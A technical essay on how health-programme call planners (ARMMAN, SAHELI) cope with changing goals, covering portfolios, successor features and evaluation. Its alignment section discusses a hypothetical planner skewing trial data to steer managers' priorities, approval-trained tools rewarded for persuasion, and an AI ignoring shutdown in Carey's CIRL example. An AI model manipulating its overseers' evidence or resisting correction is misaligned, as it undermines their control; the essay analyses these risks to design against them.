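The highest value is 10.61, so A gets the call, even though "always call B" is the better stored policy. If A is listening next week, B gets the call by the same calculation. Repeating the calculation every week gives a total value of 11.70, compared with 10.39 for the better stored policy. At weights of 1 and 3, the totals are 8.59 and 15.37, also higher than for either stored policy. At all three weights, this procedure leads to the same calls as choosing by Whittle index.

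Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy does at least as well as the best stored policy from any starting state if the stored values are exact. If those values are off by up to ε, the shortfall can be up to 2ε / (1 − b), which is 20ε when b = 0.9.

They also limit how far the combined policy can fall short of the best possible one. The shortfall is at most

2(φmax × d + ε) / (1 − b),

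where φmax is the greatest length the list of features can have as a vector, and d is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights for which the programme has stored an optimal policy. This limit is often too loose to be useful. The two policies above are optimal if only A counts or only B counts, so the distance to equal weights is 1. Since φmax is √2, the limit is 28.3 engaged weeks, but the two mothers together can have at most 20. To guarantee a loss of less than one week, the programme would need a stored policy for weights within about 0.035 of the new ones.

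In the experiments, the method did much better than this limit suggests. In one, an agent moved through four rooms and collected objects whose values changed 250 times. It earned more than twice the average reward of a rival method that also reused old policies. In another, a simulated robotic arm trained on four targets also learned to reach eight others. Both experiments had a single agent and no budget to share.

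### When the calls come out of one budget

The example above was easy because there were only two possible call lists each week. In the pilot trial, the planner chose about 225 of 7,668 mothers, so there were more than 10^400 possible lists. For every stored policy, generalised policy improvement would have to search those lists. *Reinforcement learning with combinatorial actions for coupled restless bandits* (2025) deals with a harder version, in which one action, such as an information campaign, affects several people. Choosing each round's action in that version is itself a constrained optimisation problem.

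The budget also makes each mother's stored successor features depend on everyone else's state, because under an index policy that state affects whether she gets a call. The features go out of date when many people join or leave, or when the budget changes.

One response is to treat calls as another feature, with a negative weight that penalizes each call. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (2022) does something similar for a single agent by keeping a second running total for a constraint and setting a threshold for it. But this controls an expected total over time, while ARMMAN has a fixed number of calls every week. The penalty also has to change when the other weights do. If B's group counts double, more mothers are worth calling under the old penalty than staff can reach.

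Another response is to store only policies that give each mother a fixed weekly chance of a call, like those Herlihy and colleagues use to guarantee a minimum. Each mother's future then depends only on her own state, so the software can calculate separately how much a call this week would add for her. For each stored policy, it sorts the mothers by this gain to find the best list, then compares the lists. This would keep the guarantee and need only one sort per stored policy, but nobody appears to have tested it on a health programme.

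A predict-first planner doesn't need successor features for the simplest new priorities, because engineers can use the scaling rule to multiply the indices it already has. Successor features become useful when a mother's reward has several parts with separate weights, such as listening to messages about supplements and listening to other messages.

### A goal that uses something nobody stored

Suppose the programme has stored total engaged weeks by income band and now wants to favour older mothers. It can't evaluate the new goal from those totals because they don't show the mothers' ages. If it has kept the policies and a simulator, it can rerun the policies and count engaged weeks by age. Better still, it can store a total for each mother instead of each group, so that software can later add up the totals by age, language or any other registration detail. For a programme the size of the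 pilot trial's planner group, that means storing 7,668 numbers per policy.

Behari and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, as successor features require. One of their features might be "engaged, aged 20 to 25 and educated to high-school level". Storing every combination of characteristics quickly becomes impractical, which is another reason to store results for each mother.

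This doesn't help with calcium pills, because the simulator has no record of who takes them. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) shows that some guarantees still hold when the new reward is not an exact combination of the stored features. But such a guarantee is only reassuring if the stored features closely approximate the new goal, and listening may be a poor measure of who takes the pills.

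### A few policies for a whole family of welfare functions

Programme managers may know which groups matter but not how to balance them. For this case, *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) proposes a portfolio, a small set of policies for managers to choose from. The portfolio covers the family of welfare functions described earlier, from the egalitarian rule (p = −∞) through Nash (p = 0) to the utilitarian rule (p = 1).

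A portfolio is α-approximate if, for every p in that range, it contains a policy whose welfare is at least α times the best achievable. With α = 0.9, a manager could pick any rule in the family and find a policy in the portfolio whose welfare is within 10% of the best achievable under that rule.

The algorithm relies on the fact that a policy's welfare score never falls as p rises. The best achievable score never falls either. Suppose the policy chosen at p = −5 already scores, at that p, at least 90% of the best score at p = −2. It must then be good enough everywhere in between. The software therefore works upwards:

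1. It starts at p = −ln N / ln(1/α), where N is the number of groups or other stakeholders. Below this point the egalitarian score is so close to the others that one policy covers them all. With 12 groups and α = 0.9, this is about −23.6.
2. It finds the best policy at the current p.
3. It searches for a higher p up to which that policy is still good enough, repeatedly halving the interval.
4. It moves to that p and repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches 1, where it adds the utilitarian policy.

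The number of policies is at most about 2 ln κ / ln(1/α) + 2, where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. If κ is 10 and α is 0.9, that is 45 policies, however many groups there are. The theorem requires every reward to be positive, but the default reward for a silent mother is 0. The same argument still works if κ is instead the ratio of the largest expected group total to the smallest.

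Kim and colleagues tested the method on data from 2,100 ARMMAN mothers over 12 simulated weeks. The Social Choice Language Model supplied 200 reward functions, and the software computed a Whittle index policy for each. The table shows how close each portfolio came to the best of those 200 policies at the value of p where the portfolio did worst.

| Policies kept | Main algorithm | Cheaper version | Random values of p | Random policies |
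|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.924 | 0.938 | 0.716 | 0.479 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.938 | 0.941 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.957 | 0.635 |
| 7 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.953 | 0.667 |

Two policies were enough to come within 2% of the best for every welfare function, far fewer than the theorem allows. But two policies chosen for random values of p reached 0.941 on average, so a programme could get most of the benefit without the algorithm.

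The version that needs less computation repeatedly adds a policy where coverage looks weakest. It needed seven searches for the best policy to build a portfolio of seven, compared with 69 for the main algorithm. The difference would matter if each search meant training a new policy, but here the software only had to compare 200 existing ones.

These ratios may also overstate how well the portfolio performs, because they compare total rewards rather than the rewards added by the calls. If calls add only 4% to the total, as they would at the pilot trial's rate, a policy whose total is 2% below the best loses about half of that gain. "Best" also means the best of 200 policies, so a portfolio can't make up for a good policy missing from the pool.

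In a simulation of a taxi driver serving four routes, a portfolio of eight policies reached 0.87, short of the 0.9 target. Kim and colleagues attribute the shortfall to randomness in training, because the guarantee depends on the software always finding the best policy. For disaster relief, four policies reached 0.998.

Portfolios are attractive because a manager can compare actual policies instead of choosing a value of p. One published portfolio has three policies, with charts showing how each affects mothers of different ages and education levels. But someone has to define the groups and their rewards before the portfolio is built, so one built for age and education is of little help when the new priority is women who share a phone.

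### Covering every set of weights

Managers who want to change the weights themselves need more than the best policy for each separate goal. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (Wang, 2026) gives an example with three actions and two goals. The first action earns 1 for one goal and nothing for the other, the second does the reverse, and the third earns 0.6 for both. With weights of one half each, the third action is worth 0.6 and the others 0.5. In a call programme, the third action could be phoning a mother who is both poor and older. A library with only the best policies for poor mothers and for older mothers might not include that call. Generalised policy improvement would find it, because it reconsiders every possible action each week.

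Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, build portfolios that cover every weighting of a fixed list of goals. Their algorithm, PALM, lays a grid over the possible weights, computes a new policy only where the existing ones aren't known to be good enough, and then removes redundant policies. For d goals, the portfolio has at most

d × (2 + (6/μ) ln(1/α))^(d − 1)

policies, where μ and α now set the permitted relative and absolute errors. With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, this is about 560 policies for two goals, 230,000 for three and 86 million for four. That is a worst case, and the algorithm usually needs far fewer. It also has a version for preferences that put most of the weight on a few goals, which would suit managers who usually favour one or two groups at a time. The tests involved language models, which do not share a weekly budget.

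### PreFeRMAB's preparation is for new people

Zhao and colleagues tested PreFeRMAB, the pretrained policy network described earlier, on new people, on populations whose members join and leave, and on populations with a different mix of behaviour.

In one test based on ARMMAN, 25 simulated mothers shared seven calls a week. During training, 20% of mothers were self-motivated, 20% were persuadable and 60% were lost causes. The researchers then tested the network, without further training, on new mothers of whom 40% were self-motivated, 20% were persuadable and 40% were lost causes. The average reward per mother was 5.03, compared with 3.24 when calls were made at random and 2.25 when no calls were made. The advantage persisted when fewer mothers were enrolled than the system had room for.

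Another test compared PreFeRMAB, on mothers it had not seen in training, with an earlier network trained on those same mothers. PreFeRMAB scored 4.61, the earlier network 4.68, and making no calls 2.26, so PreFeRMAB achieved about 97% of the earlier network's gain over making no calls. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training from scratch every week could cost 3 to 20 times as much as fine-tuning PreFeRMAB.

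These results are probably better than a real programme would achieve. The researchers made each simulated person's details by scrambling the numbers that determine how that person responds to calls, so the network had nearly all the information it needed to predict behaviour. Details such as age, income and education, which a real programme would use, are much less predictive. In a separate simulated population, hiding half of each person's details reduced the gain over no calls by about a fifth, from 0.90 to 0.71, when the network had trained on 21 people.

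A new reward still requires more training, because the network does not take the goal as an input. Goals that only change how much weight each mother gets may be an exception. Multiplying a mother's reward by w has the same effect on her best action as dividing the penalty for a call, λ, by w. Engineers could therefore give the existing network a penalty of λ/w for each mother in a favoured group, then adjust λ until the calls fit the budget. This is untested and should work only for penalties similar to those used in training. It does not cover goals that rank a person's states differently.

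### Networks that take the goal as an input

A more general approach is to give the network the weights on the goals along with the state. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) describes such a network, which learns by estimating the value of each goal separately and combining those values using the chosen weights in each training update. A single network can then serve many priorities, because the best policies for similar weights often have much in common. When priorities change, a manager only has to enter new weights.

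The weights may have little influence, though. Networks can behave almost identically under different weights, and *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a term to the training objective to encourage distinct behaviour. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another problem, caused by replacing the requested trade-off during training with the one the agent achieved. A simulated hopping robot that falls over after a few dozen steps achieves the same narrow trade-off whatever was requested, so the network trains on little else.

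This fault would be hard to spot in a call programme, because the right list often stays the same when a weight changes slightly. An unchanged list could be correct, or it could mean that the network is failing to respond to the weight. An index planner would be a useful check, since engineers can calculate the weights at which its list should change.

The closest public health examples are networks that choose epidemic measures for a whole population, rather than which people get a scarce service. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) trained one network on a model of Belgium's first wave to cover different balances between infections and the social burden of restrictions. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (2025) used the same type of network to set levels of vaccination, quarantine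 and limits on contact. The 2025 paper first listed every combination of measures over the whole period to find the Pareto frontier, which would be impossible for weekly lists of thousands of mothers.

### Training before there is any goal

Zero-shot reinforcement learning goes further by training without a reward. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the aim of zero-shot reinforcement learning as performing optimally under any reward supplied later, without further training or planning. "Zero-shot" here means handling a new goal, whereas PreFeRMAB's zero-shot results are for new people. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction between a changed reward and changed transition probabilities.

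*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains one common design. During pretraining, the model learns a list of features φ(s) for each state and a large family of policies. Each policy has a code z, a list of numbers, and is trained to maximize the reward φ(s)·z. When someone supplies a real reward, the software uses it to score a sample of states, finds the z that best fits those scores by linear regression, and runs the matching policy. This resembles successor features, except that the model learns the features itself and nobody has to choose a list of goals.

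*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the sample of scored states is essential. Scoring is easy if the new goal is a formula, such as triple weight for older mothers. If the goal is for mothers to take calcium pills, somebody has to collect the scores by asking them whether they do, and the model's states must contain something that predicts the answers.

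Most tests of zero-shot reinforcement learning have involved movement. *BFM-Zero* (2025) applied it to humanoid robots, and *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) tested a variant on tasks that included 16 simulated control tasks. There seems to be no published test of either zero-shot reinforcement learning or weight-conditioned networks on budgeted allocation. Both would face the budget problem described above, because a model trained on one mother at a time would still need a new price after each change in priorities.

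### What each kind of preparation costs

Preparing for more goals takes more data as well as more computing. Wang proves how much more data is needed for a single decision process with S states, when the learner can sample any state and action from a simulator. Covering every mixture of m known rewards takes roughly min(S, 1 + ln m) times as much data as covering one reward. For ten known goals, that is about 3.3 times as much, or less if there are fewer than four states. Covering any reward at all takes roughly S times as much. Listing possible goals is therefore worthwhile, even if nobody knows which will matter. ARMMAN could need more data than these results suggest, since it learns about calls only from mothers its staff have phoned.

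| Method | Work before the change | Work at the change | Goals covered | Tests on budgeted allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-first index planner | Estimate transition probabilities, compute default indices | Multiply indices, sort | Any positive weight per person | Field trials, under the default reward |
| Successor features | Compute several policies and record their results | Multiply and add, then choose a list within the budget | Any weighting of the stored features | None found |
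| Welfare portfolio | Compute and simulate a pool of policies, 200 in the ARMMAN test | Pick from a handful | Every welfare function in the family, for fixed groups | Simulation with ARMMAN data |
| PALM | Compute policies across a grid of weights | Pick from the portfolio | Every weighting of fixed goals | None found |
| PreFeRMAB | Train one network on many people | Nothing for new people, more training for a new reward | The goal used in training, perhaps reweighted | Simulation |
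| Weight-conditioned network | Train one network across many weights | Enter the weights | Weightings of the goals used in training | None found |
| Zero-shot reinforcement learning | Pretrain without a reward | Score sample states, run a regression | In principle, any reward based on the model's states | None found |

For a programme like ARMMAN's, with two states per mother, few methods would need less computing than the index planner. A portfolio could still be worth adding, because it lets managers compare a few policies before a change becomes urgent. The more elaborate methods make most sense for programmes that track detailed or continuous health measures, where a new policy takes a lot of computing and a single weight per person can't represent the likely goals.

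## What a planner should do when its goal is expected to change again

A portfolio of policies makes it quicker to switch goals, but whichever policy the programme picks still treats the current goal as permanent. The same is true of planners with new weights, learned rewards or rewards from a language model. The next change is often foreseeable, because a grant ends on a known date or flu season returns. A planner that took the change into account could start helping people before their priority rises. This gains very little for phone calls but a lot for some other services. It can also give the planner an incentive to influence managers' decisions.

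### How early to start favouring B

Suppose ARMMAN announces that mother B's engaged weeks will count triple from a certain week on, while mother A's weight stays at 1. Both are silent, and ARMMAN has one call to give. A call raises B's chance of being engaged by 0.2 a week later. Because p11 − p01 is 0.5 for her, the effect then halves each week, to 0.1 after two weeks and 0.05 after three.

Let W be B's index under the old weight (0.33), w her new weight and n the number of weeks until the switch. Whatever part of the benefit arrives after the switch counts w times as much, so

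value of a call = W × (1 + (w − 1) r^(n − 1)), where r = b(p11 − p01).

For B, r is 0.45. Like the earlier index calculation, this counts one call with none afterwards.

| Weeks until the switch | Value of calling B | Value of calling A | Better call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.78 | A |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.78 | A |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.78 | A |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.78 | B |

A planner that ignores the announcement therefore makes only one mistake, which is to call A instead of B in the last week before the switch. This loses 0.20 weighted weeks of engagement. Even if all 1,000 of ARMMAN's weekly calls involved such a choice, the loss would be about 200 weighted weeks per change of goal. The best lead time grows only slowly with the size of the change. Calling B two weeks early would be worthwhile only if her new weight exceeded 4.1, and three weeks early only if it exceeded 7.9.

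If the change might not happen, engineers can use the probability-weighted average of the possible weights, because the value of a call is linear in the weights. If the managers will either triple B's weight or leave it alone, B should get the last call before the decision only if tripling is at least about 70% likely.

Because SAHELI requires at least 12 weeks between calls to the same woman, it is worth looking further ahead. If B's turn comes five weeks before the switch, calling her then is worth 0.35, but staff can't call her again until seven weeks after the switch. Saving the call for the last week before the switch is worth about 0.52, even after discounting and allowing for the chance that she has come back on her own. A planner that expects B's priority to rise may therefore have to call her later rather than sooner.

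The usual index calculation cannot represent a change of goal on a known date. *Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities* (2024) describes the same problem for transition probabilities that drift, and tests three workarounds: using today's values, the average over all time, or the average so far. None of these would account for a switch planned in advance. Engineers could instead include the number of weeks until the switch in each mother's state. For SAHELI's 20 clusters, this would add at most 80 indices for each week of the countdown.

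### Services that outlast the goal

The halving comes from the two-state model, and nobody seems to have measured how long one call's effect lasts. Verma and colleagues kept observing mothers after the calls in their trial ended, but report results only for whole groups. If the effect fades more slowly than the model implies, starting earlier is worthwhile.

Many health services last longer than a phone call. A course of seasonal malaria drugs protects a child for about a month, a treated bed net for up to about three years, and some vaccines for decades. An upgraded health post can also serve a district for decades. If a net gives even protection for three years, a net handed out one year before a change of priorities provides two-thirds of its protection after the change. A planner allocating nets at that point should therefore give the next set of priorities more weight than today's. It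 also needs a discount factor that gives enough weight to later years. At 0.9 a week, protection a year from now counts for about 0.4% of protection today, so the later years would barely affect its decisions.

Sometimes a programme expects its goal to change but doesn't know how. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. At ARMMAN, that would mostly mean keeping mothers enrolled. A silent mother may start listening again, but once she leaves the programme, the planner can't help her under any later goal. The two-state model counts mothers who have left as silent, so the planner would need a third state for them. The extra reward also has to compare outcomes with what would have happened anyway, or the planner gains by preventing ordinary events. Every mother leaves mMitra a year after the birth, and the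 planner shouldn't lose reward for that.

### Whose priorities count

The calculation for B judged each week by the priorities in force that week. This sounds obvious, but there are other options. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out a model for comparing them, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary decision process has states, actions, transition probabilities and one reward function. Theirs has a family of reward functions Rθ, where θ stands for whatever currently shapes a person's judgements. The transition probabilities take the form

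T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

so an action a can change the person's judgements as well as the state s. The model describes one person, but Carroll and colleagues suggest that θ could also represent the combined preferences of a group, which would cover a charity's managers.

The model does not specify which θ to use to evaluate what happens at each step. Over H steps, a system could maximise the sum of rewards under the initial θ0, under the current θt at each step t, or under the final θH. In the example, these rules lead to different calls. The last row of the table shows an ordinary planner, which plans the whole future using today's weights and then replans next week.

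| Priorities that count | Two weeks before the switch | Last week before | After the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | A | A | A |
| Current, planned ahead | A | B | B |
| Final | B | B | B |
| Today's, replanned every week | A | A | B |

A planner that serves the managers' initial priorities keeps following them after the managers change their minds. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, and it gets worse if the system can influence people's preferences, because it may then push them back to their old views. Lock-in can also harm the person whose wishes the system follows. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

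Judging by the final priorities would have moved calls to B while the managers still wanted them to go to A. Under this standard, any influence the system has had is also acceptable as long as people approve at the end. Carroll and colleagues see a similar pattern in chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers, training that can reward flattery.

The current priorities look best in the table only because the date of the switch was fixed. Problems arise when the system can cause a change itself. In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. By his original preferences, each step without them is worth 10 and the first step with them is worth −100. After that he is a believer, and every further step is worth 100 to him. Over three steps, leaving him alone gives a total of 30 and converting him gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so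 the system gains by changing the preferences it serves.

A shorter planning horizon would remove this incentive, because over two steps, converting him earns nothing and leaving him alone earns 20. It would not help with clickbait, which is rewarded immediately and does its damage later.

We can't tell from the mathematics whether an influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers, in which an AI trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise. She resents the first nudge but is glad of the later ones. Many people would approve of this but object to what happened to Bob. The managers of a health programme may change their priorities because of good evidence or because of a misleading chart, and the two cases could look identical in the model.

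Carroll and colleagues examine eight rules and find that each either can reward undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their most cautious rule accepts only policies that score at least as high as doing nothing under every possible reward function. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that doing nothing always passes this test, so the rule would often recommend it. For a call planner, the rule also gives no basis for choosing between A and B if calls help everyone at least a little, because any call list then beats no calls under any positive weights. If "doing nothing" instead means keeping the old call list, the rule forbids moving a call from A to B, because the old weights favour A.

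### Influence through the managers' statistics

An allocation planner's calls help to produce the figures its managers see. If it seldom calls women who share a phone, the records will contain little evidence that calls help these women, and the managers may see no reason to favour them. This counts as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, because the managers' priorities develop differently than they would have without the system. The influence is a side effect, and it can occur even if the planner has no incentive to change those priorities.

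*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) says that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. A planner that maximises reward under whichever goal is current could meet both conditions. Suppose the managers intend to triple B's weight unless a trial period shows that calls do little for women like her, in which case they will triple A's. With triple weight, a call to a silent A is worth 2.35 and a call to a silent B 0.98, so the planner would get more reward if the trial showed little effect for B. It could bring this about by calling her only in weeks when she is already listening, when a call adds 0.1 to her chance of listening the next week instead of 0.2. The reports would then show half the effect. As with Bob, the planner would accept a short-term loss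 for a lasting gain.

SAHELI could not have planned this. It models the mothers' listening but not the managers, so none of its calculations connect a call to a later reward function. A network trained on long histories in which the goal changed in response to results might learn such a strategy without anyone intending it. There seems to be no published case of this in health allocation.

Tools that propose rewards and show people the results, such as PRIORITY2REWARD, are probably a bigger risk. If engineers trained one on how often managers approved its proposals, it would be rewarded for persuasive proposals whether or not they served the programme. Training on approval comes close to judging by the final priorities.

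One remedy Everitt and colleagues propose is to use the reward function that people would have chosen if a fixed, harmless policy had been running. ARMMAN could approximate this by calling a small group of mothers in rotation and using the results to set priorities. The planner's choices could not distort those results, and managers would also learn about women it rarely selects, but some calls would do less good.

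### Treating the goal as uncertain

A planner could also assign probabilities to several possible goals and treat the managers' instructions as evidence about which one is right. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the parameter θ that defines it, so both benefit when the human teaches the robot about θ. The paper proves that the best joint behaviour need depend only on the state of the world and the robot's current probabilities for θ.

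A planner might give equal probability to weights of 1 and 3 for B. Her average weight is then 2, which makes a call to her worth 0.65, so the planner calls A for an expected 0.78. If it could ask the managers first, it would call B if her weight were 3, for 0.98, and A if it were 1, for 0.78, an average of 0.88. Asking is therefore worth 0.10 engaged weeks for this one call, and the benefit grows with every later call that depends on the answer. WHIRL also learns from managers' instructions, but it produces a single set of rewards with no measure of their uncertainty, so it can't calculate when a question is worth asking.

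*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that planning over such probabilities is still too slow to do while a system is running, although *AssistanceZero* (2025) aims to scale the approach to a setting with about 10^400 possible goals. If no further information is coming, a call planner needs only the average weight, so engineers can put that into its ordinary index and do the extra calculation only to decide when to ask.

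Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the goal, θ, never changes, which is a serious problem for a programme whose priorities change. Suppose an instruction matches the managers' true goal nine times out of ten, and the planner again starts with even odds. After five weekly instructions to keep the weights equal, the odds against a weight of 3 for B are 9^5 to 1, or 59,049 to 1. If the managers then change their minds, five instructions to favour B only bring the odds back to even, and B gets no calls until the sixth. If the model includes a 2% chance each week that the goal has changed, B gets calls after the third instruction, however long the earlier record is.

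*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before the game begins. This assumption fits changes that follow a grant cycle or a flu season, but it excludes managers who change their minds because of what the planner has done.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) argues that uncertainty about the goal gives a machine a reason to let people correct it. The best-known objection, made in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, is that the machine may do even better by learning the goal from people first, after which it has nothing more to learn from their corrections. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts the resulting dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Defenders of the uncertainty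 approach answer that a machine that has learned the right goal no longer needs correcting.

That answer is fair, but it assumes that the right goal was among the possibilities and that the machine interprets the evidence correctly. If ARMMAN's managers now care about calcium pills and every candidate reward concerns listening, their instructions only move probability from one wrong goal to another. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyzes games in which the machine's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. In one, the error leads the machine to ignore a shutdown instruction and lose 50 points in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5 points, while the most anyone can gain is 2. If the machine always obeys the instruction, a cautious human can get 0.9 points on average. This safeguard fails if the machine can avoid situations where people can shut it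 down.

Managers may not know θ either. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people who discover their preferences only by seeing results. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that this whole approach assumes people have a fixed utility function to discover. For example, if a committee has never discussed how much an older mother's week should count, it has no existing weight for the planner to infer.

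For a health programme, the sensible compromise is for the planner to use its uncertainty about its goal to decide which questions to ask, and for an explicit instruction from the managers to replace the reward function directly. The planner then never weighs that instruction against its earlier evidence.

### Why an index planner does not resist a new goal

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that researchers first used the word "corrigible" for agents that, among other things, tolerate or assist attempts to alter them or turn them off. An index planner tolerates a new goal because the reward function is fixed in its value equations and a call can change only a mother's state. No call list therefore scores higher for making a change of goal less likely. Once engineers install a new reward function, the planner no longer uses the old indices.

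Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider agents that choose every action as if the current reward function will apply for ever, then plan again if it changes. Such agents have no instrumental goal to influence the reward function, provided the function doesn't directly affect the world and rewards depend only on the state. In the paper's example, an agent on a grid starts with a reward function that wrongly favours collecting rocks, and visiting the user corrects it to favour diamonds. Such an agent doesn't avoid the user, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds. Another agent foresees that the correction will change its later actions but still judges them by the old reward function, so it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks.

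*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls the first approach "ignorance" and lists it alongside uncertainty as a way to make agents accept changes. With this approach, ARMMAN's planner loses only 0.20 weighted weeks on a contested call in the last week before a switch, and it has no incentive to resist the switch.

Engineers could lose this property by adding foresight carelessly. A planner with a stock of bed nets might predict next year's change of priorities but still count everyone by this year's weights. It couldn't stop the change, but it could hand out the whole stock to the areas favoured now, before the new priorities take effect. If engineers also made the reward function part of the state, and let the planner's actions affect the probability that it changes, the planner would have an incentive to prevent the change.

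A planner that allocates nets needs to plan ahead, and it can do so safely if managers give it a timetable of weights and dates. The planner scores each future week using the weights listed for that week, and its model contains no action that could change a date. If managers change their minds, staff edit the timetable and the software recomputes the plan.

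## Checking a new goal before it changes who gets help

An index planner can produce a new call list within minutes after staff edit the weights, but finding out whether the new list is better takes much longer. Suppose an ARMMAN manager asks for engaged weeks to count triple for high-risk mothers. Staff can score old records under the new weights, simulate the new list or run a trial, but only a trial shows how real women respond to the new list.

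### Re-scoring old records

Staff can use a spreadsheet to apply the new weights to old records of who was listening each week. If a past season had 1,000 engaged weeks among high-risk mothers and 4,000 among everyone else, its total is 5,000 under the default reward and 7,000 under the new one, which counts each high-risk week three times. The 7,000 is the score for the old call list. Under the new goal, the planner would have chosen other women to call, and the records don't show how they would have responded.

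Re-scoring is more useful if the records come from a trial. SAHELI's pilot randomly assigned mothers to the planner's group, the round-robin group or the group without calls. Adding up each group's engaged weeks with the new weights therefore compares the three approaches fairly, even under a goal set after the trial. The comparison covers only those three approaches, and tripling a small subgroup's weight makes the totals noisier.

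To estimate how an untried list would have done, researchers use off-policy evaluation. A common method is importance weighting, which gives a record more weight if the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to make the same decision. Take 100 silent mothers like B, and suppose staff picked 10 of them at random and phoned them. A week later, 3 of the 10 were listening, as were 9 of the other 90. The new policy would call each mother with a probability of one half. Each mother who got a call then has a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and each of the others 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56. The estimated share listening is

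(3 × 5 + 9 × 0.56) / 100 = 0.20.

So about 20 mothers would have been listening under the new policy, instead of 12. But most of that estimate comes from the three women who came back. The estimate would have been 15 if two of the ten had come back, and 25 if four had. The standard error is about 7 mothers, almost as large as the predicted gain of 8.

The problem grows over several weeks because the weights multiply. With the same probabilities, 48% of mothers would get no call in seven weeks, yet their records together would receive less than 1% of the total weight. The estimate would depend on the few women whose calls happened to match the new policy.

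A real planner usually doesn't pick names at random, so a woman's chance of a call in a given week is either 0 or 1. If the old planner never called women like her, computing her weight means dividing by zero. For a single round of calls, Mate and colleagues avoid this by using a trial's random assignment. Their software repeatedly reshuffles the participants among the groups, recomputes the lists and counts how often each woman would get a call. This doesn't work over several rounds, because a different grouping would have changed who was listening later, and nobody has records of that.

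Importance weighting works better when the original decisions were random and people weren't competing for a budget. *Learning to Call* (2025), a field trial of when to send automated health messages, met both conditions. In one group, software chose one of seven time slots at random for each of 25,109 calls. The researchers used these calls to estimate what would have happened if each woman had been called in the slot where she had answered most often before. They gave each call a weight of 7 if it was in that slot and 0 otherwise.

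A plausible but untried policy had an estimated pick-up rate of 43.6%, no better than the 44.8% for random slots. The trial's own method, which pooled information across women, reached 46.3%. *Learning to Call* reports that the untried policy's shortfall is statistically significant, but only about one call in seven counted towards the policy's estimate. If the calls were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about one percentage point, so it is safer to conclude only that the policy showed no gain.

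A programme that expects its goals to change could assign a small share of its calls at random and record each woman's chance of getting one. This would make later re-scoring possible and provide better data on the effects of the calls.

### Simulating the new list

A simulation uses the transition probabilities to fill in the missing responses. The programme has plenty of records for estimating p01 and p11, but it can estimate a01 and a11 only from women whom staff have phoned. Suppose staff have phoned 50 silent mothers with B's profile, and 15 of them were listening a week later. The estimate of a01 is then 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.43.

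At an a01 of 0.3, B needs 2.4 times A's weight to get the call. At the ends of the interval, she would need about 1.5 or 6 times A's weight, so tripling her weight could give her twice what she needs or half of it. With 200 records instead of 50, the range would narrow to 1.8 to 3.5 times A's weight. Running the simulation more times doesn't narrow the range, because every run uses the same uncertain a01. A more informative test would be to run it with a01 at each end of the interval and see whether the manager would still choose the new goal.

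The trial of decision-focused learning showed that more accurate predictions don't always lead to a better call list. In *Decision-Focused Evaluation*, Verma and colleagues recommend a measure based on Spearman's footrule instead of accuracy. The footrule adds up how many places each person moves between two rankings. New weights change the ranking, so staff would need to repeat this check even if the predictions stayed the same.

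In the Social Choice Language Model study, Verma and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by making up the effects of calls on simulated mothers. This is a reasonable way to compare methods for choosing a reward, because every method was tested on the same mothers.

We can learn much less from it about real ones. The 21.5% combined gain for two favoured groups depends on how effective the researchers assumed calls to be. Whether favouring poor mothers reduces engagement among educated ones depends partly on the link they assumed between education and the effect of a call.

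The software also scored candidate rewards on the same simulated population the researchers used for the final evaluation, so its assumptions about the effects of calls were exactly right. ARMMAN's estimates of those effects would contain errors, which could reduce the method's advantage over letting a language model choose the reward. A harder test would select the reward using one set of call effects and evaluate it using another.

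### Trials when everyone shares a budget

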